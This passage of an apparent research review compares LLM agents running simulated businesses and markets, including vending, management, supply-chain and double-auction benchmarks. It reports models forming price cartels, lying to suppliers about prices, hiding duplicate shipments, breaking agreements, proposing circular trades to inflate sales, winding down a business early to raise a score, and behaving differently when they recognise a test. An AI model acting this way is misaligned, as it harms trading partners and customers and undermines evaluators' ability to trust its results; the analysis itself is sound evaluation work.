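| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
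| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three models earned less with rivals present. The differences may reflect a change in customers between the two versions as well as the externality that each firm imposes on the others. In July, for example, the arena machines stood on a busy tourist street. A cleaner comparison would put one agent at the arena's location, first alone and then with rivals.

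GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games about a third of the time, so the wins by themselves are weak evidence that it is the best. Its lead of more than $2,400 and its strong results when playing alone strengthen the case. The $164 gap between the other two means little, because Andon Labs reports margins of error of more than $1,000 in either direction for most of the leading models in this simulation.

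The larger change was in behaviour. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 took part in none in its four games, and considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Its two rivals did not collude either. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally inclined to form cartels, a split this complete would occur about once in 210 times.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the difference could come from the models' rivals as well as the new model's character. A cartel needs a partner, and Opus 5 had played with Sol, which proposed at least one agreement itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 against the same two rivals. The refusals also don't show that prices were competitive, since Fable 5 once refused an agreement but planned to match high prices anyway.

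### When a false statement counts as a lie

None of the three September models was honest with its suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it when it wrote the statement) or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In one example of the first kind, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, the discounted price it had requested from the first supplier and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price.

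In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. Every price was too low by nearly the same proportion, so the error is unlikely to be forgetfulness. The model's reasoning from the same day describes how it worked out its target prices. Opus 5.5 also claimed to have dealt with the old distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

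Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that its wholesaler already charged $2.45. The first request was ordinary bargaining, but the second message was a lie because Grok presented the price it wanted as the price it was paying.

The definition is strict enough to exclude most honest mistakes, but it probably also misses some lies. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, far more than fits in its context window. A deliberate falsehood doesn't count as a lie if the true price has dropped out of the window and the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the deception. A model with a larger window could therefore have more of its false statements classed as lies than an equally dishonest model with a smaller one.

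Much of the misconduct in the arena also falls outside the definition of a lie. Opus 5's week of silence towards Kimi K3 contained no false statement. Sol's promise to keep to $2.15 would count as a lie only if Sol's reasoning showed that it already planned to break the promise. An agent can make a promise sincerely and find a better option the next day. Lies and broken agreements therefore need separate counts.

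GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a standing instruction in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned an average of $15,515 when running alone, more than any of these models.

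Astra's result shows that a model can do well without lying, but not that lying is unprofitable. The invented price of $1.00 did get Opus 5.5 a cheaper supplier. A more capable model may earn more for many other reasons, so a useful test would compare otherwise identical runs of one model, with and without a program that blocks false claims about prices. Even then, the result would depend on how easily the simulated suppliers accept false claims, while a real wholesaler might ask for an invoice.

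### Goals, oversight and selected examples

The arena encourages aggressive behaviour in ways a real company might not. Under the single-player prompt, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profit and its bank balance, and only the final balance counts. This wording may matter a great deal, as it did in the pricing duopoly. Repeating an arena round with the same models but a goal that also mentioned the law or customer satisfaction would show how much of the collusion comes from the instructions.

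The arena also has no enforcement. An agent that reports a cartel gets a form reply, and one that joins a cartel is never fined. Penalties made a clear difference in the experiments by Garra and in *Institutional AI*, so the arena results show how these models behave when misconduct goes unpunished and don't predict how they would behave in a supervised business.

Oversight may also explain why the arena results seem to conflict with Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic reported in its release documents that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, as TechFeed notes. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios, while the arena gave the model rivals, money and a simulated year without supervision.

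According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, misconduct is more pronounced in the arena than in the single-player version. Part of the difference comes from the design, because an agent without rivals can't form a cartel or betray one. Agents can lie to suppliers in both versions, and most of the September examples quoted above come from single-player runs. Comparing how often a model lies to suppliers in each version would show whether competition itself makes it less honest.

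Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons. In May 2026, elizaOS found that Andon Labs had not published runnable code for the test, so it rebuilt the test from the paper. Andon Labs's posts show excerpts chosen from thousands of messages per run. An excerpt can prove that a model lied once, but not how often it lied. Counts such as six games out of six would show this, but they cover only a handful of games. Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

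### Agents that recognise the test

Opus 4.6 worked out in February that it was in a simulation. In June, Fable 5 used the same insight as an excuse, writing that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons like this might treat real customers better, so its behavior in the arena could make it look worse than it is.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 knew the test by name and remembered the research paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled that the paper gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity. If it assumes an elasticity of 2, it can expect a price 10% above the reference to reduce sales by about 20%, while an agent that doesn't know the paper has to discover the pattern through trial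 and error.

Fable 5.2 got little benefit from this. It finished twelfth in the single-player test with $9,628, below Opus 5 and far below GPT-6 Astra. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, sudden closures and demands for refunds. But its caution led it to place small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained poorly, it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution, and the model also had trouble keeping track of earlier events.

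Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task, unrelated to markets, that was designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the findings very tentative.

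This raises the question of whether Opus 5.5 refused to collude in September because it suspected a test, but the available figures give that explanation little support. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Such a small increase would not by itself explain a change from cartels in every game to none. However, the audits covered other situations, and awareness might be much more common in a vending-machine simulation that the models have read about.

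Andon Labs could test this by adding peralice's line to half of a set of arena games and comparing the number of cartels in each half. But a model like Fable 5.2 recognises the vending machine without being told, so even the games without the line would not show how it behaves when it believes the market is real.

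## Management benchmarks with rival companies

Vending-Bench Arena ranks agents by their final bank balance. Other benchmarks give agents a larger business, in which they decide on prices, stock, marketing, research and capacity together. Most of these also start their scoring from final profit or company value, but that figure alone is a poor measure of strategic skill because it also depends on the firm's rivals, luck and starting position.

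The same management strategy can make or lose money depending on its rivals. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed rule that keeps the same prices and stock targets throughout. In three markets against eight other fixed rules, it gained an average of about $79,000. Against seven LLM agents, it lost an average of $47,000, even though there were more potential customers per firm.

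Luck also affects results. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated market. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final wealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs.

Researchers can control for starting position by giving every model the same cash and stock. Even then, a high profit can come from a good plan made in the first week and never revised. To measure adaptation, researchers need to know what would have happened if the model had behaved differently.

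### Eight companies for 500 days

In CEO Arena, eight companies sell the same three products (cheap, mid-range and premium) to three groups of customers for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same inventory. Every seven days, the agents set prices, inventory targets and daily budgets for marketing, product development, reliability and customer support. They can also expand capacity, buy market research, fund innovation projects and bid for large orders. The program uses a logit formula like the one in the worked duopoly to divide customers among the companies.

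Many decisions take weeks or months to produce results. Extra capacity takes three to seven weeks to build, and innovation projects typically take 45 to 150 days, depending on their size. The program clears each agent's conversation every week, so the agent has to rely on its notes and company records. Agents see their rivals' prices but not their accounts. They can't exchange messages, which rules out the kind of cartel that formed in the vending simulation.

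The loyalty term in the demand formula works like a reputation, not like brand loyalty in the sense used so far. The program keeps one loyalty value per company and customer group, and raises it when recent buyers were satisfied. New and returning customers respond to it equally.

A company's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the value of what it started with. Spare capacity, product knowledge and unfinished projects add nothing to the score. In one run, GPT-6 Astra stopped reordering on day 490 and added about $34,000 to its cash in the last ten days. As in the vending simulation, a company can raise its score by winding down its business before the fixed end date.

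### Putting a fixed rule in one agent's seat

Yan and colleagues first run a market with all eight LLM agents, then rerun it with the fixed rule managing one agent's company. The other seven agents keep their companies, and both runs use the same random seed to generate market conditions. All seven can respond to the new manager, so the two markets may develop quite differently.

For an agent $B$, the comparison gives

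$$\underbrace{(S_B-S_R)}_{\text{private difference}}+\underbrace{\sum_{A\neq B}(S_A-S'_A)}_{\text{externality}}=\text{market difference}$$

Here $S_B$ is the agent's score and $S_R$ is the rule's score in the same seat. $S_A$ is rival $A$'s score alongside agent $B$, and $S'_A$ is rival $A$'s score alongside the rule. The externality is the total change in the seven rivals' scores. The main evaluation took 27 runs, with one original market and eight replacements for each of three seeds.

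The rule charges the opening prices of $40, $75 and $135, reorders up to fixed stock levels and spends $175 a day on development, marketing, reliability and support. It doesn't react to rivals, sales or the approaching end of the run. Yan and colleagues chose it from 24 candidates in markets without LLMs.

The table gives the results in thousands of dollars. The average score covers all 24 of a manager's runs, while the other columns compare only the original markets with the matching replacements.

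| Manager | Average score | Private difference | Externality | Market difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
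| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

The rule had a higher average score than five of the eight models, so a manager that never adapts can beat one that adapts badly. In the matched comparison, the rule beat only four, because DeepSeek V4 Flash did $14,000 better than the rule did in the same seat. Astra had the highest average score, but Sol gained the most over the rule.

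Some of the low scores reflect failures more basic than poor strategy. In one run, Doubao raised two stock targets to 10,000 units, spent $469,000 on stock in one day, and went bankrupt four days later. DeepSeek V4 Pro once set daily development and marketing budgets totaling $138,000 and was bankrupt within three days. The tools take amounts in cents, so a unit error could explain those budgets, though Yan and colleagues don't suggest a cause.

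Claude Sonnet 5 failed to finish its decisions in 24% of weeks, mostly because it ran out of replies, tokens or time, and its old settings stayed in force in those weeks. When Yan and colleagues repeated all nine markets twice with one of the seeds, it failed in about 9% of weeks. Its average loss for that seed fell from $318,000 to $176,000 and $195,000 in the two repeats. Its low rank may therefore partly reflect how it was deployed.

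### Astra and Sol

When Astra replaced the rule, its company earned $116,000 more and the seven rivals together did $350,000 better, so the market total rose by $467,000. The eight companies together still lost money in all three original markets, but they lost less with Astra than they would have with the rule.

Sol gained $132,000 over the rule, but its rivals did $221,000 worse, and the market total fell by $90,000. A ranking by profit alone would rate Sol's gain as highly as Astra's, even though Sol's came at its rivals' expense.

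The two seem to differ because Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue, while Sol's rivals cut theirs by less. Astra sold about 6,500 more consumer orders than the rule, and Sol about 15,000 more. On average, Astra's rivals lost $437,000 in revenue but spent $793,000 less, while Sol's rivals lost $1,066,000 in revenue and spent only $882,000 less. An agent can therefore take sales from its rivals and still raise their scores, if they were overspending and cut back because of it. Overspending was probably common, since 145 of the 216 company results were losses.

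Astra's externality was positive with all three seeds. Sol's was −$333,000, +$197,000 and −$528,000, so its average was negative even though rivals did better with Sol than with the rule in one market.

The choice of replacement matters even more. For one seed, Yan and colleagues also used an inactive manager, which leaves the initial settings in place. Astra's rivals did $170,000 better with Astra than with the rule, but $152,000 worse than with the inactive manager. The inactive manager may be an easier competitor because it spends nothing on marketing or development. Astra's benefit to its rivals is therefore relative to this particular rule. Sol's externality for that seed was negative against both replacements, at −$333,000 and −$354,000.

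### Which agents affect which

The method also gives a separate effect of each agent on each of its seven rivals, 56 in all. Yan and colleagues looked for effects whose average over five comparisons was larger than their standard deviation. Four qualified:

- DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did better when Astra was present.
- Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with Sol.
- Doubao did worse with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

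Four pairs passing this test is no more than chance would produce. If no agent affected any other and the five comparisons were independent, about five of the 56 pairs (9%) would pass. The comparisons are also not fully independent, since three of the five used the same seed. The four pairs are worth testing in further experiments, but they don't establish that particular models help or harm each other.

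The agents' notes and decisions suggest how such effects might arise. Doubao followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices in all three original markets. In one, it cut its premium product from $125 to $120 to match Pro. In another, it matched Pro's list prices of $72 and $130 for two products, then discounted them to $67 and $120. Doubao's revenue and gross profit were lower with Pro than with the rule while both versions of the company survived. This fits the idea that following a cheap rival reduced its margins.

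Doubao scored lower in the original market partly because a bankrupt company's remaining stock counts towards its score. Doubao survived until day 304 in that market but had little stock left. In the market where the rule replaced Pro, it went bankrupt on day 110, after its huge order, with stock that had a liquidation value of about $152,000.

An agent's presence may also change how much its rivals spend. Sonnet spent more on development and innovation when Sol was in the market, while DeepSeek V4 Flash spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation when Astra was present. Yan and colleagues can't tell whether Astra caused the lower spending, because the other six agents also behaved differently in the two markets.

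An agent can write notes that look adaptive and still lose money. Qwen wrote conditions for reversing its decisions. In one case, it tested a price of $40 and returned to $47 when sales missed its target. It kept similar notes in its losing runs, and 13 of its 24 results were losses.

### Human-designed strategies as a yardstick

Each model in Business Arena starts with $80,000 in capital and runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 days. It chooses suppliers, sets prices, buys advertising, applies for permits and answers customers' questions. The supplier offers come from real listings on Alibaba.com, whose parent company employs most of the researchers.

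The 60 rivals in Business Arena are scripted sellers. For example, one type charges 95% of the median competing price, and another charges three times its cost. No model won more than about 2.5% of the market's orders on average, so a model's prices cannot have had much effect on its rivals. The benchmark therefore tests adaptation to changing demand, costs and tariffs more than strategic interaction.

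To estimate how much profit was available, Pan and colleagues wrote several complete strategies that use only the information the models can see. The best strategy starts by buying small amounts of many products. It uses sales to update its estimates of demand and profit for each product in each country, and moves money towards the combinations that do well. It finished with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average.

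| Seller | Final net worth | Capital use | Stock sold | Margin on orders | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-designed strategy | $436,195 | 310% | 61% | 73% | $0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 199% | 66% | 52% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 167% | 94% | 39% | under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 150% | 76% | 49% | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | 84% | 95% | 35% | $6,200 |
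| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 31% | 39% | 12% | $51,750 |

Capital use is the money a seller invests relative to its starting capital, and it exceeds 100% when the seller reinvests its earnings. The best human-designed strategy bought 52 different products, while the two leading models bought only seven or eight. That strategy also had a much larger margin than Sol and Opus 4.6, which sold nearly everything they bought but at lower prices relative to cost.

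The gap shows that far higher profits were possible with the available information, but it doesn't show that human managers would beat these models. The team that built the arena also wrote the strategies and could use its knowledge of how the simulation works, while a model starts each run without that experience. Four of the six published strategies also finished below Gemini's average.

The skill measures help explain a model's earnings but capture adaptation less well. One records how often an agent refreshes its information about market conditions, events and tariffs. Sol scored 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 10%, yet Gemini earned more, so checking the market often is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for using the information well.

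After tariffs changed, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, recalculated its prices and stopped selling to the United States until it could pass the cost on to the buyer. It earned $2,136 on the resulting order. MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales on the same route without updating its costs and lost $34 on an order. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either model behaves this way.

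Pan and colleagues also built a tool that saves the complete state of a run, including the agent's context and files, and can resume the run from that point. Researchers could use this to test strategic adaptation directly by forcing a rival to cut its prices, much as Tran and Yu forced cartel members to cheat. They could then compare the agent's response with the result of leaving its prices unchanged.

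So far, Pan and colleagues have used the tool to search for better runs. They continued a Qwen model's business in several ways and kept the two most promising versions, selecting every day in one search and every five days in another. The five-day search ended with $108,878 and the daily search with $93,111. This is a single comparison, but it fits a market where purchases take time to pay off, so the business that looks best after one day is often not the best later.

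### Twenty retailers and unequal results

*Market-Bench* also measures how competition affects the market as a whole. Twenty retailers, each run by a different model, start with 22,500 in funds. In each of six rounds, they bid for stock in an auction, then set prices and write a slogan that determines which customers see them. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the highest average profit, 36,589, while the median model made less than 2,000.

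Inequality increased quickly. The Gini coefficient of the retailers' wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the four largest sellers' combined share rose from 23% to 33%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, about the same as in a market with 10 to 12 sellers of equal size. The market therefore had several winners and no monopoly, but only about 40% of the retailers were still active by the end.

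Retailers dropped out because they failed to obtain stock, not because they went bankrupt. The game has a bankruptcy rule, but funds can't fall below zero in the published setting because the program rejects bids that exceed a retailer's funds and unsold stock costs nothing to keep. One small Qwen model never submitted a valid bid and earned nothing in any run. It failed to follow the required format, so its results are weak evidence about its strategy.

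Profit was closely related to the share of customers' demand that a retailer could supply, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Its correlation with how well the slogans matched the customers was only 0.16. OpenAI's o3 filled the largest share of orders, 42%, but still made less profit than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which filled 22% at a higher margin.

The clearest sign of adaptation is in the retailers' slogans, which changed most after the first round of results and then became increasingly similar. *Market-Bench* interprets this as imitation, since the retailers could see each other's slogans and sales. With only six rounds, it is hard to tell whether any retailer would eventually have found its own niche.

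### The same problems with different rivals

*ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model's rank depends on its competitors. The models run a breakfast cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 simulated days. They set prices for 12 products and plan production, purchasing, marketing and finance. The score is the company's final value, including expected future cash flows, which reduces the incentive to run the business down before the last day.

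Each of six models faced the same 100 business problems twice, first against five companies that followed fixed rules and then in a market with the other five models.

| Model | Average value with fixed-rule rivals (millions) | Average value with LLM rivals (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 252 | 235 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 206 | 187 |
| GPT-5.5 | 186 | 195 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181 | 188 |
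| Claude Opus 4.6 | 177 | 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169 | 264 |

DeepSeek did best against fixed rules, and Gemini did best against other models. Gemini came last on 22% of the problems against fixed rules but never against other models. The same model won in both conditions on 21 of the 100 problems, slightly more than the 17 expected if each winner were picked at random from the six models.

The low agreement on individual problems is partly due to luck. Each model played each problem once per condition, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same model would win if they repeated a condition unchanged. Gemini's average gain of 95 million is far too large for luck to explain. The model itself may have changed between experiments, because companies can update the models they serve.

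Zhang and colleagues describe Gemini as a strong "competitive responder". The scores alone don't establish this, since a company with a fixed plan would also gain if its new rivals left it more customers or charged higher prices. Researchers could test this by replaying Gemini's decisions from the first condition against the LLM rivals. If the replay did nearly as well as the live model, the gain would come from the market and not from Gemini's responses.

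The simulator also helps the agents. When a company orders more production than its factory can handle, the simulator skips some of it, and when it can't read a reply, it substitutes a default decision. It skipped production items 3,761 times and used default decisions 275 times. A final value can therefore partly reflect the simulator's decisions.

### Trading partners and inflated sales

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a market where companies depend on each other as well as compete. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers negotiate and trade for 90 days, each starting with $7,000. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five companies. The agents can message each other freely. They must also handle spoiled stock, late deliveries, bad weather and a festival with known dates but unknown size.

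Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the tested roaster, averaging $15,925 over three runs. GPT-6 Astra followed with $14,369, but the difference between the two was smaller than the typical variation between Sonnet's runs. Sonnet was trading with copies of itself, which may have helped. A simple rule-based roaster earned $3,163 and beat three of the eight models.

The two leaders made their money differently. Astra had $45,778 in sales and a gross margin of 40%, while Sonnet had $35,560 in sales and a gross margin of 52%. Sonnet paid much less for its coffee beans. It is unclear from the final result how much of this came from adapting to its partners. For instance, one farm is cheaper but often delivers late or short, which agents have to discover. Comparing a company's orders from each farm before and after its first bad delivery would measure learning more directly.

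Sugiura and colleagues also tested whether pressure leads agents to inflate their accounts. They gave both roasters a revenue target. Companies can meet such a target through *circular trades*, in which they sell goods to each other and back again at inflated prices. If one roaster sells coffee worth $500 to the other for $2,000 and buys it back at the same price, each records $2,000 in sales, although no coffee has reached a customer and neither has gained any cash.

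The first roaster also appears to have made a profit of $1,500, because the coffee cost it $500 and sold for $2,000. At the end, the simulation removes most such profits by reducing the recorded value of stock to its market price, which it calculates without counting trades between companies that sold to each other. The recorded value of the coffee falls from $2,000 to $500, which cancels the profit. The sales remain in the accounts, so the trade still helps to meet a revenue target.

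Astra proposed circular trades to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them all, but other models often accepted. Astra didn't lie to suppliers when it ran a vending machine alone, so honesty in one business task doesn't guarantee honesty in another with a different target and a willing partner. Testing one model in isolation would miss this kind of misconduct, just as it would miss cartels.

### Why the rankings disagree

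Four models appear in both Business Arena and ERPBench. The table ranks them against each other by average final value.

| Model | Business Arena (scripted rivals) | ERPBench (fixed-rule rivals) | ERPBench (LLM rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The type of rival alone can't explain this pattern. Business Arena and the first ERPBench condition both use programmed rivals, yet they put Gemini and Qwen at opposite ends of their rankings. Gemini's success in Business Arena also suggests that it doesn't need LLM rivals to do well.

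The tasks reward different skills. In Business Arena, Qwen used only 22% of its capital and paid an average of $25,000 in fines for trading without permits. Its final net worth was $47,956, so it would still have finished fourth without the fines. Its main problem was finding enough worthwhile products to buy, whereas in ERPBench every model makes the same cereal products. In *Market-Bench*, a model that bids badly has nothing to sell, however well it sets prices.

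Differences in deployment explain some of the other apparent contradictions. Claude Sonnet 5 came second to last in CEO Arena, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first in CoffeeBench. Sonnet 5.5 is the newer model, and Sonnet 5 often ran out of its weekly allowance before it finished a decision. The agents in the two benchmarks also use different software and keep different amounts of their history.

Some results also match across benchmarks. In both CEO Arena and Business Arena, Sol did better than Qwen 3.8 Max, which did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Business Arena used a preview version of Qwen. Astra finished first in CEO Arena and close behind the leader in CoffeeBench, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than a simple rule-based strategy in both. These comparisons cover only a few models, but they suggest that large differences in management ability carry over between markets more reliably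 than the ranking of models with similar scores.

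## Comparison with human markets and real businesses

A management benchmark can show which model runs a simulated company best, but the company's customers and suppliers are simulated too. Researchers need outside evidence to judge how closely the results resemble real competition. The most precise comparison is with laboratory markets, where people trade under fixed rules that LLM agents can also follow.

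### A classic market with LLM traders

Vernon Smith published the best-known of these experiments in 1962. He gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and let them trade in a double auction, where buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until the two meet. The competitive price is the one at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. No trader could calculate this price, because nobody knew the others' limits, yet trading prices moved close to it within a few rounds. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) describes this convergence as remarkably reliable, even with few traders.

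In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers run by LLMs. On each side, the limits rise from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at $2.00, so the competitive outcome is six trades at that price. In each turn, the program picks a trader at random and shows it the best current bid, the best current asking price and the history of offers. The trader can accept the other side's price, improve on its own side's best offer, or pass. A round lasts up to 300 turns, and a run has five rounds. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models, using one model per market.

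The table compares the first round with the fifth. The price spread is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
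| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |

None of the LLM markets fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, but after five rounds its prices were about as scattered as the human traders' prices in their first round. In the last round, the human traders' prices were typically 7 cents away from $2.00, compared with 23 cents for GPT-5.4 mini and 56 cents for Gemini.

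The number of trades is an imperfect measure of efficiency. Five trades can capture all $7.50 of the possible gains, because the sixth would match a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00 and so have nothing to gain. Smith's traders may therefore have been fully efficient from the start, whereas GPT-5.4's traders captured only 36% of the possible gains in their worst round.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures seem to come from a single session, while the LLM figures are averages of ten runs. Its direction is much more certain, because economists have reproduced Smith's result for decades. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024), an earlier replication, also found no convergence, using different models and a looser way of matching bids to asking prices.

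### One cent at a time

Most of the LLM traders' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. This protects a trader's profit if the offer succeeds, but it uses up turns. Six trades in 300 turns allow 50 turns per trade, but closing a one-dollar gap between the best bid and asking price a cent at a time takes 100. GPT-5.4's traders mostly waited until the gap had almost vanished, while Gemini's accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents. This explains why GPT-5.4 completed the fewest trades.

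Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is still a failure because the market wastes gains and gives misleading prices until it converges. That is fair, but the traders knew from the prompt only that orders were capped, not what the cap was, so they couldn't judge how long to hold out. Repeating the experiment with the cap stated would show how much of the problem is poor judgement and how much is missing information.

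After one side of a GPT-5.4 market made the first offer, traders on the other side nearly always opened at their own limit, which left them no profit. They could have started with a more profitable offer and revised it later. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, buyers made much larger concessions than sellers. Nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements to their offers exceeded 25 cents, while over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent. Supply and demand were mirror images, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles, and it probably explains why prices in these markets stayed above $2.00.

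The smallest model behaved most like people. Struski and colleagues cite a 2025 study of simulated investors by Wang, Xu and Zhang that found the same, but they didn't design their own experiment to test model size, and two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

These results also affect how to interpret the experiments on collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treated high prices in their double auction as a sign of collusion, which assumes that LLM traders would otherwise reach the competitive price. Struski and colleagues found that this assumption fails even when traders can communicate only through their offers. The comparison between sessions with and without messages is still valid, because the sessions differed only in the messages. Agrawal and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more doubtful, since two models may bargain differently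 even if neither tries to collude.

LLMs do reproduce some other laboratory results. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested LLMs in markets where traders only forecast the next price. In a *positive-feedback* market, high forecasts push the price up, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise. In a *negative-feedback* market, high forecasts push the price down, as when farmers expect a high price, plant more and create a glut. People follow trends more in positive-feedback markets, and so did the LLMs. The study also compared LLMs with people on how long prices took to converge and which forecasting strategies they used, which is a stricter test than checking the direction of one effect.

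### More sellers

Human experiments on coordination usually vary only the number of firms. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier Cournot experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms. There was some collusion with two firms, and output was near the equilibrium level with three. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines the results of earlier experiments with those of two new ones, which had 368 participants. Collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

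Part of this effect arises because breaking a collusive arrangement is more profitable when there are more firms. In the worked Cournot example, where the price is 13 minus total output and a unit costs 1, a firm that breaks an arrangement to share the monopoly profit raises its own profit by 12.5% when there are two firms and by 56% when there are four. Under permanent retaliation, the discount factor needed to deter this rises from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* adjusts the payoffs to remove such differences and finds no direct effect of the number of firms. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a sample of managers, the people LLM firms are usually meant to represent, showed no statistically significant difference between markets with two and three firms.

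The closest LLM counterpart is the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, who added identical sellers to the logit duopoly. They report percentage price increases for two to five sellers, and seem to measure all of them against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. With four sellers, for example, they report an 11% increase, and prices in their example run settled between 1.58 and 1.65, about 11% above 1.47. If the other settings stayed the same, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so the sellers kept more of their pricing power than the percentages suggest.

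| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Implied average price | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | about 70% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | about 40% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.52 | about 25% |

On this reading, LLM sellers, like people, coordinate less well in groups of four or five. Unlike people, they coordinated better in groups of three than in pairs, and groups of four or five still charged well above the competitive price. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, the market of four raw-history agents also stayed above the competitive price, settling at the monopoly price, although it ran only once.

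LLM markets often run for hundreds of rounds, while many human experiments stop after a few dozen, so time might explain the difference. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested this with markets in which people chose output for 1,200 periods. Markets with two firms slowly became collusive, as an earlier study had found. None of the markets with four firms became permanently collusive, and their average output always stayed above the equilibrium level, so more time alone doesn't explain the difference between four human firms and four copies of one model.

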